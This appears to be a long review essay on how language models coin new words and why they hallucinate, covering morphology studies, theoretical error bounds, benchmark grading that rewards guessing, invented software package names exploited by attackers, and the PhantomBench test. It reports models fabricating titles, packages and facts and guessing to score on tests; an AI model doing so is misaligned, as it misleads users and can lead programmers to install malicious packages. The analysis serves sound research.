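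Hofmann and colleagues next selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the Pile, and measured how much more probable that noun was than the missing one under GPT-J. The margin was larger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for nouns that occur ten times or fewer. This held for all ten endings, including the most regular, and for all twelve prompts. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

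That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Training pushes a model to give common words a high probability, so a model that had learned the rule for "-ness" and had also memorised "selfishness" would show the same frequency effect. Hofmann and colleagues themselves raise the possibility, at the start of their published paper, that a model stores examples but generalizes only by rule. The frequency effect is good evidence that regular words are stored, but it is little help in determining how GPT-J arrives at "friquishness".

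They also found that frequency mattered more for the endings with more competition between "-ity" and "-ness", as theories of analogy predict. This may be partly because they measured the gain from frequency as a percentage of the margin for rare words. That margin is smaller for the endings with more competition, so even if being common added the same fixed amount to every margin, the percentage gain would be larger for those endings.

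### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English to choose between the two nouns. Eleven people judged each adjective. The researchers took the majority choice as the human answer and scored everything else against it, including GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they asked it to choose a noun.

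| Agreement with people | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ive" | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| "-ous" | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counts each word once matched people best, in line with earlier research on how people extend patterns. This suggests that "manipulativeness" is one example among many for people, however often they have heard it, whereas each repetition seems to add to its influence on GPT-J.

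The human answers are a weak standard, though. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the volunteers' agreement was 0.90 for "-ish" but only 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". They all agreed on "rebelorousness", but for many adjectives a vote or two must have decided the "human answer". With 50 adjectives per ending, GPT-4's 40% is also not clearly different from guessing.

A second comparison uses real words. Work by Needle and colleagues suggested that people find rare words more familiar if they can recognise the parts. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare words and used the probability GPT-J gave each one as a stand-in for familiarity. Words with recognisable parts scored slightly lower than the others, the reverse of the human pattern. Across a larger set of 19,320 words, frequency accounted for 75% of the variance in GPT-J's scores and 37% of the variance in people's ratings.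 However, the probability measures how likely GPT-J is to write a word after a prompt like "Word:", not how familiar the word is, so a rare word can score low even if it looks familiar.

### What does the better fit show?

The evidence is much narrower than the claim in the University of Oxford's press release *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, which presents the result as a fact about ChatGPT and language models in general.

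The exemplar model matched GPT-J only slightly better than the best rule learner did. Its lead was 2.6 percentage points on "-ive", which was not statistically significant, and 4.6 points on "-ous", which was. Even the exemplar model disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten adjectives, so something else also affects GPT-J's choices. The evidence from GPT-4 is weaker still. On the 50 "-ive" adjectives, the exemplar model agreed with GPT-4 on 25, the number expected by chance, and the rule learner on 24. On "-ous" the scores were 40 and 38.

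The exemplar model's good fit to GPT-J's choices also doesn't establish how GPT-J makes them. GPT-J contains neither a list of words that it searches one by one nor a list of written rules. The comparison shows that its choices depend on frequent, similar words in a way that one particular rule learner does not capture. Another program that used finer rules, or weighed several rules against each other, might do as well as the exemplar model.

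Intervening on a model is a more direct way to study mechanism. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, did this for the choice between "a" and "an" in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They first trained a probe on the vectors that represent words before the first layer, using words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on words where the two conflict, such as "hour" and "university". The probe was right on 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 of these exceptions in the three models, so its predictions followed sound rather than spelling. When they removed the direction the probe had identified, a second probe did no better than chance.

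They then made 500 artificial word vectors, similar to real ones, and varied only the amount of this direction. They put each vector into a Chinese sentence as an unknown word and had the models translate the sentence into English. As they increased the amount, the models' preference after "I saw" shifted from "a" to "an". Because the vectors were artificial, the models could not have stored an article for them.

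This is about as rule-like as behaviour can be, since a single property decides the outcome. But Kim and Lee use "rule-like" only for what the models do, and don't claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. The choice between "a" and "an" also has almost no exceptions once sound is taken into account, and an exemplar model that compared words on that one property would give the same answers. The experiment establishes which property the models use, but not whether they would handle "-ity" and "-ness" the same way.

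Other recent tests have had mixed results. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) compares people and transformers on made-up Spanish verbs. Some real Spanish verbs have an irregular "L-shaped" pattern, in which the "I" form shares its stem with the subjunctive ("digo" and "diga", but "dices"). When one in ten of the training verbs followed this pattern, the most realistic proportion tested, a made-up verb's resemblance to real L-shaped verbs strongly affected the model's choices but had no significant effect on people's. This suggests that the model relies more on analogy than people do.

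*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested five transformer designs on 15 invented verbs. The models gave the expected stem for 43% to 49% of the verbs, compared with 33% for people. When nine in ten of the training verbs were L-shaped, the models' scores fell to between 32% and 42%. More examples should strengthen both a rule and an analogy, so neither explains the drop.

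For phrases, *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes a program that judges new adjective-noun combinations by analogy with common ones. Its results were often similar to people's, but it did worse on new combinations than the best language model, so that model must be using more than this kind of analogy. By contrast, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that models extended a sentence pattern only when they could rely on similarity of meaning, whereas people could also extend it from form alone.

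The contrast between types and tokens may not be so sharp either. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), transformers handle a new structure better if their training includes a wider variety of structures of the same type. Variety in training can help a model learn a pattern, even if token frequency later determines which of two learned patterns it uses.

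### Do existing forms block new ones?

Blocking occurs when one word keeps another out of use, as "arrival" does with "arrivation". Linguists call the similar effect in phrases preemption. English speakers say "the sleeping cat", but they avoid "the asleep cat" and say "the cat that was asleep". Presumably they have noticed that other people always choose the longer phrase. They also tend to avoid putting new adjectives that look like "asleep" before a noun.

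Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. They asked models to choose between sentences such as "The asneld cat purred softly" and "The cat that was asneld purred softly". The control adjectives, such as the made-up word "blelming", did not begin with "a-". The table gives the percentage of choices that put the adjective before the noun. The figures for people come from an earlier study by Boyd and Goldberg.

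| | Real, like "asleep" | Real control | Nonce, like "asneld" | Nonce control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

With real adjectives, all four models avoided the same phrases that people avoid. With nonce adjectives, people showed a 26-point gap, while the models showed almost no gap or a reversed one. The models could sort the nonce adjectives into the two classes almost perfectly when asked, so they were able to detect the "a-".

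The comparison isn't exact, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two written ones. There were also only 40 items, so GPT-5.4's reversed gap of ten points amounts to four items. But no model came near the human pattern. Bonial and colleagues argue that text records only the phrases people used, so predicting the next subword token does little to make a model learn from the absence of phrases they avoided.

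Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using real verbs. People say "donated the books to the library", not "donated the library the books". Guo and colleagues measured how much less probable the odd version was than the usual one. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, the difference was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with one dominant alternative and 0.91 for equally common verbs without one. Further training with altered frequencies shifted the difference in the direction the researchers had predicted.

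Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to this measure because the difference can grow when the usual version becomes more probable and the odd one stays exactly as probable as before. They trained small models on conversations between children and caregivers and measured only the probability of odd sentences such as "Tommy laughed me". They removed the sentences in which somebody "made" somebody laugh from one copy of the training text, and the same number of other uses of "laugh" from another. If "made me laugh" preempts "laughed me", removing it should make "laughed me" more probable, but "laughed me" became less probable.

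Wang and colleagues think the models treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me", because verbs like "boil" allow both patterns ("boiled the water", "got the water to boil"). The predicted effect appeared only when they removed the construction for every verb at once, and it was weak. The models were tiny, and the test covered six verbs.

Models avoid familiar mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether competition from the usual form is the reason. Only Bonial and colleagues tested nonce words that people avoid using, and the models did not avoid them. All three studies concern phrases, so their findings may not apply to words.

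### Invented words in Irish

Models coin words more readily in languages in which they are less proficient. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of ChatGPT, a larger one and a "Mini", to translate three English texts about science and technology into Irish. They chose technical texts because a pilot test with general news had produced no invented words. They found 73 invented nouns and verbs. The larger model produced 21, of which 71% followed the rules of Irish word formation, and Mini produced 52, of which 40% did.

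Some of the invented words are quite well made. For "we sequenced", the larger model took the noun "sraith" (a series), softened its first consonant as the Irish past tense requires, and added the ending for "we" to get "shraitheamar". For "microcontroller", it built "micririaltóir" from a correct prefix and a real word for a person who controls something. Others are well formed but make no sense. Mini translated "windmill" as "gaothmhoill", which joins "wind" to "delay", probably because "moill" looks like "mill". Still others break the rules, like "aknowimid" for "you know", which contains a letter that isn't in the Irish alphabet.

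Irish already had words for many of the meanings the models coined words for. They wrote "géanómóireacht" for "genomics" instead of "géanómaíocht", and "blaide" for "blades" instead of "lanna". An established word can block a new one only if the speaker remembers it in time, and the models had probably seen these technical terms too rarely to recall them. The procedure also encouraged coining to some extent, because whenever a model left a word in English, Castilho and colleagues told it to translate the text again and include that word.

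They did not search the models' training text, which isn't public, so some of the 73 may be copied from it. They note that many resemble mistakes made by people learning Irish, and such mistakes are likely to appear online. The percentages measure how many of the words were well-formed, not how many the models formed themselves.

### Can a model explain its own coinage?

In May 2026 the blog Language Log published *"Actorive"??*, in which Matt Rips recounts an exchange with Google's Gemini about a word the model had apparently made up. Gemini kept using the adjective "actorive" in a discussion of linguistics, in phrases like "actorive eventuality recovery". Rips could not find the word in the Oxford English Dictionary or through Google. When asked whether it was a real word, Gemini answered "No — not really" and suggested "agentive" instead.

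Rips then asked the model whether it had coined the word. It called "actorive" a "productive analogical formation", modelled on words like "agentive" and "causative". A few paragraphs later, it described such words as "genuinely rule-governed lexical innovations". The answer therefore included both analogy and rule as explanations, without acknowledging that they are rival accounts.

The model's answer is weak evidence for either. The model wrote it after using the word, in response to a question that already suggested a coinage. Its training text surely contains many explanations of how new words arise, and one of those could fit "actorive" even if the model had copied the word from an obscure document. The model cannot search its training text to check. In the comments on the post, one reader called this kind of self-explanation one of the less reliable things models produce, and Rips agreed.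 Another recalled that ChatGPT had once supported a coinage with a false etymology of "smile".

Such a report could in principle draw on the hidden states that produced the word, since attention gives a model access to earlier positions in the conversation. This exchange doesn't test whether it did. Experiments also give reason for doubt, because models' answers about language often don't match how they use it. Kim and Lee found that the direction that controls "a" and "an" did not play the same role when they asked models directly about the sounds of words. The models that Bonial and colleagues tested grouped "asneld" with "asleep" when asked, but still put "asneld" before the noun.

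## Why does predicting text lead a model to name things that do not exist?

Developers train a base model to predict text, and each new batch of documents mentions people, papers, court cases and software packages that earlier batches did not. For each subword token, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 6.9 for a probability of 0.001, 13.8 for 0.000001, and infinite for zero. A model that predicts well must therefore give some probability to names it has never seen. It has learned what such names look like but not which of them exist, so it spreads that probability over names that fit the pattern.

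For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The other two chatbots gave different wrong titles, and all three answers were plausible titles for a dissertation in that field.

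Predicting text well can conflict with writing truthfully. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, because people often write such things. But a model that writes posts like this from scratch will produce mostly false ones, because its training text doesn't include what most people had for lunch.

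### Writing one name, piece by piece

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and found that they repeatedly recommended the command "pip install huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package of that name. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and the correct command for installing its command-line tool puts "cli" in square brackets.

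The table shows how a model might write the name, with made-up probabilities.

| Text so far | Next piece | Probability | Other likely pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip install | hugging | 0.70 | the start of another package's name |
| pip install hugging | face | 0.99 | almost none |
| pip install huggingface | - | 0.40 | an underscore or a bracket |
| pip install huggingface- | cli | 0.60 | hub |
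| pip install huggingface-cli | end of line | 0.90 | a second package |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.15, so the model would write this command in about one answer in seven. The model recalls "face" after "hugging" because the company's name appears throughout the training text. The hyphen and "cli" come largely from a pattern, since many command-line tools have package names that end this way. The full string probably appeared in the training text too, because users typed "huggingface-cli" to run the tool after installing it. The model never compares the finished name with a list of packages.

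The error is that the model gives the whole name a probability of 15% when it should have almost none. Kalai and Vempala reject the piece-by-piece procedure as a statistical explanation, even though only some endings lead to a real package once the hyphen is there. Any assignment of probabilities to whole documents can also be written as a series of probabilities for the next piece, so the procedure by itself adds no errors.

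### A lower bound on invention

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts well must state falsehoods at some minimum rate. They use the word "factoid" for an arbitrary claim that may be true or false, such as what somebody had for lunch. Their main result rests on these assumptions:

- The training text consists of n documents drawn independently from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one factoid, and all of these are true.
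- False factoids far outnumber true ones. The number of true ones is at most e⁻ˢ times the number of false ones, where s is large.
- The training text gives no clue as to which unseen factoids are true. They are all equally likely to be true, and they all have the same expected frequency in future text.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, the factoids it writes with a probability of one in a million each have an average probability of one in a million in real text. Miscalibration measures the total mismatch between the model's probabilities and these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

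The monofact rate, MF, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n. For any confidence level 1 − δ, the bound holds with at least that probability:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

By the Good-Turing estimate, MF is close to the probability that the next fact in real text did not appear in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen factoids about that much probability in total. Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

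Suppose the training text has 10 million documents with one fact each, and 2 million of these facts appear only once, so MF is 0.2. Suppose also that miscalibration is 0.01, there are a million false factoids for each true one, and δ is 0.01. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.002. With 99% confidence, at least 18.8% of the factoids the model writes are false.

The bound is much weaker when there are fewer ways to be wrong. A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so e⁻ˢ is 1/364 and the third term alone is 0.82 at the same confidence. Even if every birthday in the training text appeared only once, the formula's lower bound on the hallucination rate would be at most 18%.

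Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much higher in general. They describe a calibrated program that usually repeats memorised facts but picks a random unseen factoid with probability MF, so it hallucinates at a rate no higher than MF.

The bound is of limited help in explaining invented titles. A published paper normally appears in several places, including indexes and its authors' web pages, so few references should occur only once in a large collection of text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many. Much the same should hold for well-known software packages.

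In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on data they controlled. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In T5, a small transformer trained further on synthetic biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition cut hallucination by only 8 to 10%, and only when it came early in training. Late repetition increased hallucination. The results from these small models support the theory's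 prediction that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

### The same estimate as Baayen's P

The monofact rate is Baayen's measure of potential productivity, P, applied to facts instead of words. If a model imitates a corpus well, roughly a fraction P of the words it writes with a given suffix should be new.

This is a healthy rate of coining words with a suffix, but for facts it is close to an error rate. The difference comes from two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, which hold for facts about lunches or birthdays but not for a live pattern such as "-ness". The first is that errors vastly outnumber valid possibilities, but most unseen words that fit "-ness" are acceptable. The second is that the examples already seen don't indicate which unseen ones are valid, but familiar words do help English speakers judge new ones, as when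 they favour "foolishness" over "foolishity".

Kalai and Vempala draw a similar contrast between a made-up book title and an inequality that nobody has written before, such as 17 < 124398, which anyone who knows arithmetic can safely produce. "Friquishness" is more like the inequality, and "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, is like the book title.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make the link between novelty and error explicit. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. Under nearly the same assumptions as Kalai and Vempala, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

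hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones. If K/|U| is one in a million and δ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of what the model writes beyond its training text is false. Miscalibration does not appear in the formula.

Das and Srivastava's experiment shows how much the assumptions matter. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, and had people and larger models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new, probably because the simple models' output was so garbled. A text only had to be well-formed to pass, so a better model could presumably write thousands of new reviews that would. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern extends to modern language models.

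### From recognising valid text to producing it

Kalai and colleagues (2025) generalise the bound by comparing writing with a simpler task. Imagine a pile of texts, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors chosen at random, and a classifier that has to sort them. Any language model can do this job if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Writing |V| for the number of valid texts, they prove that

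error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

If a model mislabels 10% of the pile and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes is wrong. When it mislabels an error as valid, it has given that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it instead mislabels a valid text as an error, it has given that text too little probability, and a calibrated model must give the missing probability to other texts.

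A model can spell almost perfectly and still invent names. Spelling has patterns, so a model learns to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely writes the wrong one. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it is missing from the training text, no classifier can do better than guess.

The new version also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". For birthdays, the term that was 0.82 shrinks to 2/364, or about 0.005. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a further term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, for N training examples. With 10 million examples that term is 0.04, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is closer to 15%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

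### Can a model escape by abstaining?

A model can avoid the bound entirely by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator, which answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because "I don't know" is uncommon in real text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also states that models can abstain when uncertain.

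Das and Srivastava's result that giving up calibration is not enough does not contradict the example of the program with the database. That program never states a fact it was not given, so it does not innovate about facts. The important question is whether a model keeps making kinds of claims it cannot check. Das and Srivastava's proof assumes that the model gets no feedback on whether its outputs are true, and they add that such feedback may let a model innovate with fewer errors.

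Chat models receive feedback but still invent things. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

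Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 and should abstain. They moved the claim about grading into the title when the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

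The mathematics of the incentive to guess is sound, but the 2025 paper does not show how much of what current chat models make up is due to that incentive, because it includes no experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of grading. A search tool would help with many questions, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive returns whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge two other reasons to be careful with the bounds, and accept that real text may permit lower error rates than their idealised world does. Real facts overlap, so a post about Alexa Wilkins's lunch also implies that she has eaten at that restaurant before. Many facts are also partly predictable, so a model that learned who always eats the same lunch would make fewer errors.

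### Invented package names

Invented package names are easy to count because a registry lists every package that exists. They are also a security problem because an attacker can register a name that models often invent, put malicious code in the package, and wait for programmers to install it.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the code and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the original task called for. They then checked every name against lists of real packages from January 2024.

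Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% did not exist, including 205,474 distinct made-up names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

To test whether the invented names were random slips, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same invented name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A name that recurs every time must have a high probability at each step, even higher than "huggingface-cli" in the example above. This fits their finding that discarding improbable subword tokens did not reduce the number of inventions. However, 81% of the different invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

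Few of the names were near-misspellings. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, 37.9% were three to five away, and 48.6% were six or more away. They take this as evidence that most invented names differ substantially from real ones. However, adding "-cli" to a real name takes four changes, so this measure can't distinguish a name built from familiar parts from an arbitrary string. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, and only 0.17% were packages that had been deleted from PyPI.

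Package names are less arbitrary than the facts the bounds describe. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, and three were right more than 75% of the time. These three models had some information that distinguished real names from invented ones, but still wrote invented ones. Further training on valid answers cut one model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

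In the newest replication, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released by March 2026. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names each model mentioned did not exist. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.80%. Churilov concludes that these models name nonexistent packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did, and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier.

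The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements, the lines that load a package into a program, and did not ask the models to list packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

Invented names are hard to count even with a complete registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave invention rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction involved packages that programmers install under one name and import under another. The earlier versions had counted some of the correct import names as inventions.

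All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from a registered package. This is weaker evidence of misremembering than it seems, because the registries are now so full that 81 of the 104 are within two characters of a real name. Churilov suggests that some of these names come from tutorials that refer to a package informally, and others from overextended naming patterns. For example, "@ember/service" is a correct name for a part of the Ember web framework. The models extend this pattern to installation commands, but Ember supplies that part only inside its main package.

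Package names that models invent can also become real. Of 2,282 names the five models had invented, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Lanyado published a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", and Willison reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Publishing the package made the name real without changing the hidden states of a model that already recommended it.

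## How do models respond when asked about plausible things that do not exist?

When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the model supplies the false name. Users can also supply one, for example by misremembering a title or repeating a false name from another chatbot, and the model then has to recognize that it refers to nothing. *HalluLens* (2025) tests this with names made by mixing real ones, such as the supposed animal "Penapis lusitanica". PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's test, covers 62,411 invented items and 23 models.

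### How PhantomBench makes its items

Jung and Gonen's program makes new words by splitting two real words at a common prefix or suffix and joining the start of one to the end of the other. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term from medicine, science or law with these new words, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

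The program creates entity names by finding short phrases that recur in many names of the same kind and attaching rarer words to them. For example, it combines "Methods in", a common phrase in conference names, with the rarer "Intelligent Human" to form "Methods in Intelligent Human". Other results include "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Delta Air train crash".

Recombination of this kind often produces something real. Of the program's 109,573 candidates, 28% occurred in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.6 trillion subword tokens, and 5,549 occurred more than a thousand times. Jung and Gonen discarded the candidates found in Dolma and removed some of the entities built on overused phrases. They counted the remaining 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities as non-existent.

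A few of the candidates with no match must be real. In the discarded group, 3,402 candidates occurred exactly once and 1,895 exactly twice. A standard extension of the Good-Turing method estimates that a corpus misses at least n₁²/(2n₂) items by chance, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers seen once and twice. That gives about 3,050, or 4% of the candidates with no match. This is a rough figure because the formula assumes independent occurrences, but Jung and Gonen got similar figures from two checks on 2,260 items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using web search, classified 4.6% of the items as real. Another 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients", though some of these variants mean something different. Removing either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

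A more serious problem is that a new term, like "friquishness", can be legitimate even if nobody has used it. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" does not occur in Dolma, but a doctor could use it for a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that explains the term this way is interpreting the compound correctly, yet PhantomBench counts the answer as a hallucination unless the model makes clear that it is guessing. A model can't work out the date of the "Delta Air train crash" from the words in its name, so the results for entities are better evidence of invention.

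Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the invented items from 1 to 5, along with 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities. Invented terms scored 3.9 for plausibility and real terms 3.5, while invented entities scored 3.7 and real entities 4.3. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few real items, a true difference could easily have gone undetected, and the raters' agreement on the plausibility of terms was barely better than chance. Invented entities were rated significantly less specific than real ones (2.6 against 3.6); they sounded more like general descriptions than proper names.

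### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen asked four main kinds of question. The first, "Does the term 'X' actually exist?", leaves open whether X exists. The other three ask what X means, when it began and where it took place, so they assume it exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each response abstained, for instance by expressing doubt or asking for more context. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

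The table gives the percentage of responses that treated the item as real, for the six models that answered questions about the full set.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
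| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

On average, the models were twice as likely to treat an invented item as real when asked what it meant as when asked whether it existed. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages a great deal, but the ratio is still about two to one without it (22.8% versus 10.2%).

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Questions about dates and places also presuppose that the item exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B was fooled by them less often than by the plain question about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of acceptable answers matters too, because many different texts could pass as a definition but far fewer could pass as a date. Consistent with this, models invented answers more often when asked about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts than when asked about dates and places. The scoring may also understate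 the models' errors on dates, because a response such as "X did not begin at one particular time" counts as abstention even though it treats X as real.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, isolated the effect of presupposition by changing only the wording around each claim. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. The more strongly the wording presupposed a claim, the more often models agreed with it, whether it was true or false.

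The plausibility of the item had a smaller effect. Models were somewhat more likely to describe an invented item if it resembled the real item it was based on or if a language model gave it a higher probability, but these correlations were only about 0.2.

A response that abstains can still contain made-up details. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 contained something false or non-existent. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted the "Delta Air train crash" but then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

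### Larger, reasoning and newer models

Jung and Gonen tested the other models on smaller sets of about a thousand items each. The next table gives the percentage of responses that treated an invented entity as real.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
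| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 31.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 27.7 |

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates generally fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one when the question presupposed that the thing existed, though the two models are also different versions.

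Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinate more than other models. But they did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, and Gemma 3 12B, which does not reason, did worse than any of the reasoning models on most questions. GPT-OSS improved when it reasoned for longer. However, at the medium reasoning setting, it finished only a quarter of its answers about where a term came from before reaching the length limit, and the reported rates exclude unfinished answers.

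Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. They also read 240 responses in which a reasoning model had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning.

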